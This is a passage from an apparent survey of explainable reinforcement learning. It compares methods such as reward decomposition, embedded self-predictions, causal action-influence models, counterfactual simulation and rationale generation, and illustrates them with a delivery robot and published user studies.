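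If the simulation keeps all the possible paths, the fall into the canal appears, but only for the foil, the short way. The long way ends in a delivery, and the short way ends in either a delivery or the canal, so no outcome is unique to the long way. Only the version that looks for unique outcomes of both actions can answer the bystander: "If I took the short way, I could end up in the canal." This answer leaves out how likely a fall is, unless the template has a place for the probability.

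Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey in which 82 people read pairs of sample explanations about the grid with the monster. From each pair, they chose the one that better helped them understand the agent, and afterwards they reported which properties had guided their choices. The samples explained either the next action or the whole policy, and gave either every consequence or only the contrast with the second-best option.

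Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured only preferences, not how well participants could predict the agent's behaviour, so it is unknown whether the preferred explanations taught them more. The researchers also note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial. The preference for plenty of information counts slightly against contrastive explanation, since one of its main attractions is that it leaves most things out.

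### Splitting the reward into parts

The answer "I could end up in the canal" would still be true on very thin ice, where the robot does take the short way, so explaining the choice requires comparing the risk of a fall with the extra steps of the longer way.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, do this by keeping the parts of the reward separate. Many reward functions are sums, but an ordinary agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part and chooses the action with the highest sum. For the delivery robot on ice, which again can't turn round, the parts are:

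| Part of the reward | Long way | Short way | Advantage of the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 18 | +2.0 |
| Steps | −5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Falls | 0 | −5 | +5.0 |
| Total | 15 | 10.1 | +4.9 |

The last column is called the reward difference explanation. It breaks down the gap of 4.9 that the bare Q-values leave unexplained.

The separate values are useful only if each one reflects what the agent will actually do. Those from an earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), don't, because HRA calculates each value as if the agent would act for that part of the reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out.

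The separate values showed the cause. Taking the treasure ends the run. The value for gold therefore favoured staying in play, since the agent could still go and fetch some gold, while the value for treasure assumed that the agent could pick up the treasure later. The sum made waiting look better than either. The corrected method first finds the next action that is best overall, then moves every part's value towards what that action would bring:

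$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Here *c* is one part of the reward and *a*⁺ is the best overall action in the next state. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part reaches its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, but in Cliffworld their values were very close to the exact ones.

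### The fewest reasons that decide the choice

Three parts are easy to read. But the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten, and listing them all would defeat the purpose of a contrastive answer. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If Δ_c is the fact's advantage over the foil on part *c*, the total disadvantage is

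$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

and the explanation is the smallest set of parts whose advantages add up to more than *d*. To find it, the program adds advantages in order of size, largest first, until they exceed *d*.

For the robot, *d* is 2.1, from the extra steps. The largest advantage, 5.0 for falls, exceeds *d* by itself, but the 2.0 for delivery would not have. A second set contains the disadvantages that make the advantages in the first set necessary, which here are only the extra steps. A template turns the result into "I took the long way because the short way risks a fall, and that outweighs the extra steps."

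This answer is better than the one from simulation alone because it changes when the choice changes. If the chance of a fall were 1%, the short way would be ahead by about 2.0 on steps and behind by 0.7 on falls and lost deliveries combined. The explanation would then be that the steps saved by the short way outweigh its small risk.

The engineer who wrote the reward function still sets the weights. The robot's sentence leaves out the delivery because the delivery makes a smaller difference to the reward than the fall does. A customer waiting for the parcel would probably have preferred to hear about the delivery.

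Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method in case studies for people who build agents, showing the explanations as bar charts instead of sentences. One agent had to land a simulated spacecraft. Its reward included shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide training, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The same was true of most other decisions. The agent landed safely, but its decisions depended very little on the rewards that the engineers ultimately cared about.

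Another way to split a Q-value is by time. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a drone that can collect either four coins, one after another, or a treasure worth the same in total. The Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure. A list of the reward expected at each step shows that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner and its discount factor shrinks later rewards. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for Atari video games to produce such lists, with little loss in performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by time and by part of the reward.

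### Choosing by predictions that people can read

Reward decomposition still explains actions in units of reward. A value of −5 for falls could mean a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 50 or a guaranteed penalty of 5. Some rewards also can't be split into useful parts. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or time runs out.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, split up the future instead of the reward. An engineer chooses features that people understand, such as falls, steps and deliveries. The agent learns to predict how much of each feature will follow an action if it then keeps to its own policy. A second network, the combining function *C*, calculates the Q-value from these predictions:

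$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\bigl(\hat Q_F(s,a)\bigr)$$

where *Q*_F is the list of predicted features. For the robot on ice, the predictions are 1 delivery, 5 steps and 0 falls for the long way, and 0.9 deliveries, 2.9 steps and 0.1 falls for the short way. A combining function that multiplies them by 20, −1 and −50 gives the usual 15 and 10.1. The answer can now cite a one-in-ten chance of a fall, which means something to a bystander who has never seen the reward function.

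The combining function receives only the predictions, so the agent's choice depends on them alone. Training adjusts the predictors only to make them more accurate, not to increase the reward. This helps keep the number labelled "falls" from coming to represent something else.

The combining function is often more complicated than a weighted sum, which makes it less clear how much each feature contributes to the gap in Q-value between two actions. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a technique that moves in small steps from the foil's predictions to the fact's, measures how strongly the Q-value responds to each feature at each step, and averages the results. Multiplying each feature's average by the difference in that feature gives contributions that add up to the whole gap. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound. They then select the most important contributions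 in the same way as for a minimal sufficient explanation.

In the experiments, building an agent around such predictions did not make it worse at its task. Over ten training runs each in CartPole and the spacecraft task, the agents did as well as standard ones. In Tug of War, a strategy game that the researchers built in StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 features eventually won nearly every game against its training opponent.

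The explanations also exposed mistakes. A CartPole agent near the right end of the track pushed the cart left, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason. When the researchers mirrored the situation, putting the cart near the left end, the agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation now gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

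In Tug of War, the agent lost a game to an unfamiliar opponent after adding only one building to a lane under heavy attack. It had enough resources to defend the lane, but the explanation showed that it expected to gain more from damage in the other lane. The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost this way in training. In both cases, the explanation was useful because it contained the agent's mistaken expectations. The researchers presented the explanations as bar charts and did not test them with users.

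### Learning how each reward influences the agent

Some engineers can't or don't want to rebuild an agent to make it explainable. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train additional networks alongside it. Each of these "influence predictors" learns from the agent's experience how strongly one source of reward is felt in each state. Its learning rule is

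$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The rule ignores the sign of the reward, so a penalty nearby counts as a strong influence.

When a user suggests a different action, the software simulates both courses of action. It averages each predictor's values along the two paths, finds the influences that differ, and puts them into a template. In a simple grid world, one resulting explanation is that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while "going up feels safer". The word "feels" comes from the template and doesn't correspond to anything the software measures.

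In a study with 81 people, participants predicted which way the agent would go around coloured shapes, without knowing which shapes were dangerous. The researchers arranged the first trial so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed an explanation and tested two more predictions. The share who got both right was 86% with experiential explanations, 67% with average Q-values, 63% with a heat map of values and 55% with no explanation. With about 20 people in each group, experiential explanations had a statistically significant advantage only over no explanation.

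A second study had 96 participants and used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers replaced the game's pictures, for example turning zombies into ducks, so that knowing Minecraft wouldn't help. The share of correct predictions rose from 40% before the experiential explanations to 71% after them, and did not rise in the other groups. But the researchers used the influence with the highest value to determine the correct answer, and the explanations contained the same kind of information. The score therefore partly measures whether people understood the explanation rather than whether they could foresee the agent's behaviour.

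The learning rule also shares HRA's weakness of assuming that the agent will always head for the source of reward in question, even if that source is a danger. A high value in the grid world therefore means that the agent could easily reach the danger, not that it is likely to. The predictors also favor nearby objects far more than the agent does. The 2022 version of *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a discount factor of 0.5 for the grid-world predictors and 0.99 for the agent. A reward ten steps away therefore keeps about 90% of its weight for the agent and 0.1% for the predictors.

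This fits the results of the fidelity tests. In the grid world, the combined predictors picked the agent's action 72% of the time. That rose to 83% in states with an influence above 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds. In Crafter, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's by only about 3% on average, but they picked the agent's action just 73% of the time. When two actions are almost equally good, a small error in their values can reverse the choice.

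### What these answers require

Foil policies and experiential explanations both need a simulator or a learned model of the world. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses van der Waa and colleagues' simulation approach and also accepts foils in everyday words such as "conservative". Kim, Chen and colleagues note that real applications may not have a simulator. Learning a model from data doesn't always solve this problem. If the trained robot always avoids the icy canal path, a model of what happens there has to rely on the few times the robot tried the path early in training.

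Reward decomposition and embedded self-predictions don't need a simulator to answer a question, because the agent has already learned its predictions. But they too need experience of the actions the agent rejects. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that accurate explanations require substantial exploration during training.

The foil must also be something the agent can do. If the bystander asks why the robot didn't wait for the ice to melt, and the robot has no action for waiting, there is nothing to simulate. Methods that compare Q-values are more limited, because a Q-value covers only one action followed by the agent's own policy. If the robot can turn round, it would leave the canal path before reaching the ice, so reward decomposition would give the useless answer about two extra steps. Foil policies avoid this problem, which is the best reason to accept their added complexity.

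### Wrong predictions and wrong expectations

A prediction about the foil may be wrong about the world. It may also be right about the world but differ from what the agent learned to expect, and this second error is easy to miss.

Suppose the city starts to grit the canal path, and the chance of a fall drops from 10% to 1%. The robot's Q-values don't change, so it keeps taking the long way. An up-to-date simulation would value the short way at 16.3 and the long way at 15. An engineer could use this result to see that the robot needs retraining, but it doesn't explain the robot's choice, which still depends on the old risk.

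Yau and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an agent that learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of past experience. The agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A simulation with fair cards would not have shown this mistaken expectation.

They also prove that Q-values alone aren't always enough to work out afterwards what an agent expected to happen. For example, when the chance of a fall is 2 in 69, both of the robot's routes have an expected total reward of 15, so someone who knows only that value can't tell which route the robot expects to take.

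One solution is to record the agent's expectations during training. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a "belief map" of the states it expects to visit. If the agent stores its values in a table and starts them all at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives exactly its Q-values. This exact match isn't guaranteed if the agent uses a neural network. The maps are also pictures, so a method that answers in words would still have to put them into words.

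### Whether the expected result produced the action

This assumes that the agent chooses by comparing expected results, and many agents don't. In actor-critic methods, one network learns to output actions directly, and a second, the critic, estimates future reward to guide the first one's training. After training, the agent can act without the critic. If the robot were such an agent, its network might have learned to turn away from the canal whenever the orange lamp was on. The gap of 4.9 would explain why training favoured this habit, but the robot would not have calculated it that morning.

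Lin and colleagues make this objection to van der Waa and colleagues' method, whose explanations they consider unsound because nothing ties them to the agent's own calculation. The objection applies equally to experiential explanations, which come from networks that play no part in the agent's choices. Belief maps are a partial exception because, although the agent doesn't use them to choose actions either, under certain conditions they agree exactly with the Q-values it does use.

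Reward decomposition, Towers and colleagues' lists of future rewards, and embedded self-predictions avoid the objection when the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, because the explanation then uses the same numbers that the agent combines to make its choice. However, these methods only work if an engineer trains the agent this way from the start or retrains it.

Even then, the explanation covers only the last stage of the decision. It shows that the predicted fall decided the choice, but not whether the prediction came from the ice or from the lamp. It also lists the +5.0 for falls and the +2.0 for delivery as separate reasons, although the same accident accounts for both. A method needs information about how the events in the task cause one another to explain that ice makes a fall possible and that a fall prevents the delivery.

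## Explaining by a causal model of the task

The bystander now knows that the robot has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the canal if it takes the short way, but not why. Someone who had never seen ice might conclude that the canal path is always dangerous, or that this robot is clumsy.

A causal explanation fills this gap: "I took the long way because the canal path is icy. I could slip on the ice and fall into the canal, and then I couldn't deliver the parcel." From this, the bystander can work out that grit would make the short way safer, though nobody mentioned grit. The best argument for explaining an agent by a causal model of its task is that a person who knows the causes can answer new questions without asking the robot. Miller's survey also suggests that people prefer explanations that give causes to ones that give probabilities.

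A causal model also links the fall and the lost delivery, which reward decomposition lists as separate reasons, in a single chain.

### A graph with actions on its arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. Each equation calculates one variable from its direct causes. Variables whose causes are outside the model, such as the weather, need no equation. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

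An agent's actions affect which causes matter. Ice, for example, leads to falls only if the robot takes the short way. Madumal and colleagues therefore label each arrow with an action, and give a variable a separate equation for each action that influences it. They call the result an action influence model. For the robot, let "ice" be 1 on an icy morning and 0 on a dry one. The expected numbers of falls and deliveries are then

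$$\text{falls}_{\text{short}}=0.1\times\text{ice},\qquad \text{falls}_{\text{long}}=0,\qquad \text{deliveries}=1-\text{falls}$$

The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. The model has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, and attack. Arrows labelled "train a unit" lead from the numbers of depots and barracks to the number of units, because an army needs both. The graph ends in two reward variables, the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.

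An engineer draws this graph by hand, and the software learns the equations while the agent trains. It stores each step of play and uses regression to fit only the equations that belong to the action taken in that step. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Madumal and colleagues argue that a person can specify the direction of causation much more easily than model the whole task, and that data can then confirm or refute the graph's arrows.

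### Comparing two chains

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. A new depot raises the number of depots, which allows more units, which destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. A long chain would overwhelm the listener, so a "minimally complete" explanation keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the rewards, and the variables just before the rewards. Madumal and colleagues keep the rewards because psychologists have found that goals matter most when people explain actions.

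A "why not?" question requires a second chain. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the chain for the fact, which runs from depots to units to destroyed enemies.
2. It finds the chain for the foil, which runs from barracks to units to destroyed enemies.
3. It uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would be the better choice. Here they are the same as the current ones, except that the agent would have 3 depots.
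4. It discards everything that is the same in both cases, which leaves 1 depot against 3, and adds the goals of the action the agent took.

A template turns this into the answer that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, so as to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The algorithm finds that the agent has too few depots for more barracks to be worthwhile, which is a good contrastive answer, but the sentence omits most of it. The sentence contains neither number and doesn't mention barracks. The goal it adds belongs to both chains, so by Lipton's standard the goal doesn't explain the choice. The sentence also starts from the variable that the action changes and omits what that change depends on. For the delivery robot, the same template would leave out the ice and produce something like "taking the long way is more desirable, to have fewer falls,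 because the goal is to have more deliveries".

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict what an agent would do next. For each equation, a program calculated how much the variable would change, then predicted the action linked to the largest change. This assumes that the agent takes the action with the largest effect, so a wrong prediction may result from this assumption rather than from the equations. The best equations predicted 94.7% of actions in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot whose continuous movements the method can't represent well. In most tasks, simple linear regression did about as well as a neural network.

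They then ran a study with 120 people in four groups of 30. Participants watched five short clips of a StarCraft II agent and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. One group received causal explanations, and another received a more detailed version. A third group received explanations from an older method, which names a variable that the action is likely to increase. The last group saw only the clips. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

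| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people learned very little from the clips alone. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly and the group without explanations about 4.2. The causal explanations were significantly better than both the older method and no explanation, while the detailed version was not significantly better than either. Participants did slightly worse on clips that required combining several causal chains than on clips that repeated a chain they had already seen.

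People also rated the causal explanations about 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on a five-point scale than the older method's for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. How well people felt they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. The causal groups also saw a picture of the relevant part of the graph next to each sentence, so the study doesn't show how much the words alone contributed.

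### Actions that make other actions possible

The same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), started instead from explanations that people wrote. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. Many mentioned a future action that depended on the present one, for example that the agent wants barracks so that it can train soldiers.

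Psychologists call it an opportunity chain when A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm lets ice form the next day, and the ice makes someone slip. When an agent builds barracks to train soldiers later, the training is the "distal" action. An explanation that mentions only the barracks and the final goal leaves out the training.

The new method adds two learned parts to the hand-drawn graph. The first is a small decision tree that serves as a surrogate model. The second is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, which predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions.

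When a user asks why the agent did not take another action (the foil), the software slightly shifts the values at the tree's branching points until the tree predicts the foil. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a depot, but the tree would predict building barracks if the agent had just under 2. The software keeps this condition only if it also lies on the foil's causal chain, and then adds the distal action to the explanation.

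In another example, the user asks why the agent trained a marine, a basic soldier, and didn't build barracks. The first method's explanation would be that the agent did this to have more units and destroy more of the enemy. The new method's explanation is that the army has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training a marine enables an attack. Unlike the first explanation, this one includes the current situation.

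The tree also predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six tasks:

| Task | Best equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree's advantage is unsurprising, because the tree learned from the agent's choices. The equations describe the task, and only the assumption about the biggest effect connects them to what the agent does.

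In a second study, 90 people each saw three tasks built in StarCraft II, with a different kind of explanation for each. They predicted the agent's next action in the first task, where it fought an enemy, and in the second, where it rescued a missing unit. In the third, they had to help the agent build something, so they chose their own next action instead.

| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
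|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% correct | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Working together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every task, but significantly better than the causal ones only in the shared task. They probably helped more there because a good partner needs to know what the agent will do next, which a distal explanation includes. The original causal explanations were not significantly better than no explanation in either the rescue or the shared task.

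### Building the model from the user's concepts

The StarCraft II graph contains only variables that an engineer chose. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from concepts the user associates with the task, such as "on a ladder" or "next to the skull". Someone supplies example states with and without each concept, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The user then proposes a different plan, the foil, and the software runs it in the agent's own model of the task or in a simulator. If the foil fails, the software looks for the missing precondition, a condition that an action needs in order to work. If the foil works but has a higher cost, the software looks for the concept that raises an action's cost.

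In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. Walking left would run the character into the skull and kill it. To find out why the move fails, the software lists every concept that was absent when it failed, including "no skull on the left". It then takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil and tries the move in the states it reaches. Whenever the move works without one of the listed concepts, that concept can't be a precondition, so the software removes it. The software bases its explanation on the concepts that remain. If none remain, it reports that the user's concepts are insufficient, which Hayes and Shah's method doesn't do when a predicate is missing.

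To explain why a user's suggestion costs more than the agent's plan, the software looks for the lowest cost it has observed for an action when a certain concept is present. For example, if the user suggests attacking the skull and the agent's plan costs 20 in total, the software would answer that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

Each explanation comes with a confidence value, because a concept may survive the search by luck. Suppose that a concept is present in a share *p* of all sampled states, and that the software initially gives it a probability *π* of being a precondition. If the classifiers make no mistakes and the action has worked *n* times, always with the concept present, Sreedharan and colleagues' formula gives the confidence

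$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,p^{\,n}}$$

With *π* at 0.5, five successes raise the confidence to 97% for a concept that is present half the time, but only to 63% for one that is present 90% of the time. In the experiments, the search found the right precondition for all four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the confidence was barely above 50% for three of them because the concepts were so common. In two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the search found the right cause of the higher cost with more than 99% confidence.

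The method is less suited to the delivery robot, because Sreedharan and colleagues developed it for tasks without chance. For tasks with chance, they propose simulating the foil several times and explaining, for example, the worst run, while searching for preconditions as before. The worst run along the canal path ends in a fall. But the robot crosses the ice safely nine times in ten, so the search would soon find a successful crossing and remove "the path is dry" from its list of possible preconditions. The cost search would miss the ice too, because it uses the lowest cost of a step, which is the same on ice as on dry ground, rather than the average cost, which would include the risk.

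Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the explanations with students. When a foil failed, 19 of 20 preferred to hear the missing precondition over just being told which action had failed. For costs, the number who preferred explanations that used concepts is 16 of 20 in the paper's main table but 14 of 20 in its appendix, and the lower figure would fall just short of the usual standard for significance. In another experiment, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After a mistake, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a heat map that highlighted the switch. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. Because the students were playing the game themselves, this result shows that preconditions teach people the rules of a task, but it doesn't show that they reveal how an agent makes its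 choices.

### Simulating other versions of the scene

A fixed causal graph is awkward to use in traffic, where each driver's behaviour depends on everyone else's and the relevant causes change from second to second. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that replaces the graph and needs only a simulator that can run the scene forward in many plausible ways.

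In one scene, another car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. To explain this, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued. In some, the other car keeps its speed, and in others it turns or stops. CEMA records whether the self-driving car changes lanes in each simulation, then finds the features that best predict the lane change, such as "the other car is slower than us". The idea comes from a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which events tend to occur with the outcome.

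CEMA gives two kinds of answer. "Teleological" answers refer to the car's goals. CEMA averages each part of the reward, such as travel time or collisions, over the versions with a lane change and over those without one, and reports the largest difference. "Mechanistic" answers refer to what the other vehicles do, and use the weights of a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change. In one sample conversation, the passenger asks why the car isn't going straight, and CEMA answers that going straight would increase the time to the goal. When the passenger asks why, CEMA gives the cause, which is that vehicle 1 is slowing down.

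These comparisons can mislead if the simulations start too early. Suppose CEMA simulated 100 mornings for the delivery robot, some icy and some dry. The robot takes the short way only when it is dry, so none of its short trips would end in a fall, and the short way would look faster and perfectly safe. For questions about goals, CEMA therefore starts its simulations just before the action, when the path would already be icy. The car's planner also tries different manoeuvres from that point, so the simulations include the foil. The delivery robot's policy would not try the short way on ice, so someone would have to force the robot to take it.

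Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four traffic scenes, and the causes it identified agreed with experts' explanations. It still found the main causes in a version of the lane-change scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The results also held with far fewer than 100 simulations and with less accurate predictions of what other drivers would do.

They then asked 54 people to explain the same scenes, and had 200 others rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. On a five-point scale, CEMA's explanations scored about 0.2 points higher than the human ones, a difference that was significant only when the raters didn't know which were CEMA's. Participants who had seen the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than those who had not. But those who had seen them had all seen both kinds, so it is unclear how much of the difference in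 trust was due to CEMA.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) has a language model put what-if questions to a simulator instead.

### True of the task, false of the agent

A causal model can describe the task perfectly and still give the wrong reason for what the agent did. For example, the robot responds to the orange lamp instead of the ice, but the lamp doesn't make anyone fall, so a correct graph of the task has no arrow from the lamp to a fall. Any explanation based on that graph will cite the ice. Improving the graph can't correct this, because the mistake is about what the robot responds to, and the graph only describes the canal.

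Madumal's team makes this objection to its own first method. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so the explanations are what Miller calls justifications, which give the merits of an action but not the process that led the agent to it. The agents in these experiments were also "model-free", meaning they learned which actions to take without explicitly learning how the task works. The graph therefore doesn't correspond to anything they were designed to learn.

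The decision tree was meant to solve this problem, and it does bring the explanation closer to the agent's behaviour. But the software then removes every condition that isn't on the causal chain, so the explanation would omit the lamp even if the tree showed that the robot's choice depends on it.

A second response is to learn the graph from the agent's experience. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, draw an arrow from one variable to another only if the first helps predict the second even when all the other inputs are available. In a test with deliberately misleading correlations, their method identified 99.3% of the causal links correctly. They use the learned model both to explain the agent's behaviour and to simulate experience for training the agent.

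In a StarCraft II task, the learned graph correctly showed that the agent builds supply depots because barracks require one and because depots limit the number of marines. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not explored building workers enough to reveal the link. A person drawing the graph by hand would have included the arrow and credited the agent with knowledge that its experience didn't support.

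This makes the explanation more faithful to what the agent could have learned, but not necessarily to how it decides. After training, the policy is a separate neural network that can choose actions without using the causal model. The lamp would also interfere with the test for arrows. If it is lit exactly when the path is icy, neither the lamp nor the ice adds information once the other is known, so the test could drop both.

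A third approach intervenes on the trained agent. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb an agent's actions and measure how its total reward changes. From the results, they learn a much simpler causal model that responds to disturbances approximately as the agent and its surroundings do together. In tasks such as robot table tennis, the method revealed biases and failure modes in trained policies. This model describes the policy as well as the surroundings, because the policy reacts to every disturbance. But pushing the delivery robot off course wouldn't show whether it was responding to the lamp or to the ice.

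Sreedharan and colleagues can take samples from the agent's own model if it has one, but they assume that the agent reasons correctly with that model. They warn that if it doesn't, an explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than they should. CEMA comes closest to answering the objection, because the agent itself makes the decisions in the simulated scenes. Like *STACHE*, it could detect the robot's dependence on the lamp if the lamp was among the features and could vary independently of the ice. But so far Gyevnar and colleagues have demonstrated it on a planner that explicitly weighs time and safety, an easier case than a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

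The more recent *CausalXRL* (2026) also learns causal graphs for model-free agents. It reports good predictions of behaviour in four standard tasks, and experts in a small exploratory study found its explanations useful, but graphs with hundreds of variables are still hard to learn and display. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) notes that causal methods for sequential decisions, including those of Madumal, Gyevnar and Kekić, work at the level of the environment or the policy. Switching the lamp on and off in a simulation would show that the robot's route depends on the lamp, but not how the network turns a lit lamp into a decision to take the long way.

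## Explaining as a human player would: generators trained on spoken reasons

A courier who avoids the canal path on an icy morning might say, "It looked slippery, so I played it safe." The courier doesn't know how their brain turned the sight of ice into a decision, and may be wrong about what prompted it. But the answer satisfies most people who ask and gives them some idea of what the courier will do next time.

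Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) argue in *Rationalization* that an agent can explain itself as a human player would. They point out that people are sometimes not conscious of the reasons for their own behaviour and make up a plausible account when pressed. Listeners still accept the account as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. An agent's explanation could therefore help people without describing the agent's algorithm, as long as it resembled what a person controlling the agent would most likely have said.

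Explanations like this suit people with no technical training, who have heard them all their lives. The software trades some accuracy for speed, so it produces explanations fast enough for someone working alongside the agent. It needs no predicates, simulator or causal graph, only recordings of people explaining what they are doing. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) later replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

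### Translating a move into a sentence

Both studies treat explanation as translation from the internal data of the game Frogger into English. The player guides a frog up the screen, first between moving cars and then across a river on floating logs. The frog can move in four directions or stay still.

A translation program learns from pairs of texts with the same meaning, so the researchers needed a written version of each move. In the 2017 study, this version included the state before the move, the action, and the state after it. Each state consisted of the frog's coordinates and the contents of the board, and the software wrote all of this as one long string of symbols. Any consistent notation will work. For the delivery robot, the string could be "fork, icy, parcel; long way; long way, icy, parcel", and its translation "It looked slippery, so I played it safe."

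The translator is an encoder-decoder network. The encoder goes through the string one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary in the form of a list of numbers. The decoder starts from the final summary and produces the sentence one word at a time, using the words it has already written to choose the next. A single summary can lose details from a long string, so the network also has an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder go back to the encoder's earlier states. Before each word, it scores every position in the string for relevance and turns the scores into weights:

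$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{score}(d,h_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{score}(d,h_j)}},\qquad c=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i$$

Here *d* is the decoder's current state, *h*ᵢ is the encoder's state at position *i*, and *c* is the weighted average that helps choose the next word. If the string had only two symbols, one for the ice and one for the parcel, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The next word would then depend mostly on the ice.

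These weights come from the translator, which doesn't use the agent's own network. They therefore show which parts of the board influenced the sentence, but not which parts influenced the move.

The string also has no place for a foil. Players often contrast their move with an obvious alternative without being asked, and the generator learns to do the same. One of its sentences explains a move to the right by citing the cars to the left and in front. But a user can't ask it why the frog didn't simply wait.

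### What "accuracy" measured in the first study

For the 2017 study, 12 players from three continents thought aloud while they played, then matched their transcribed remarks to particular actions. This produced 225 pairs, very few for training a neural network, so Ehsan and colleagues used the remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces suitable sentences for each type of situation and move. They applied it to every possible combination of state, action and next state, kept a fifth of the results for testing, and trained the network on the rest.

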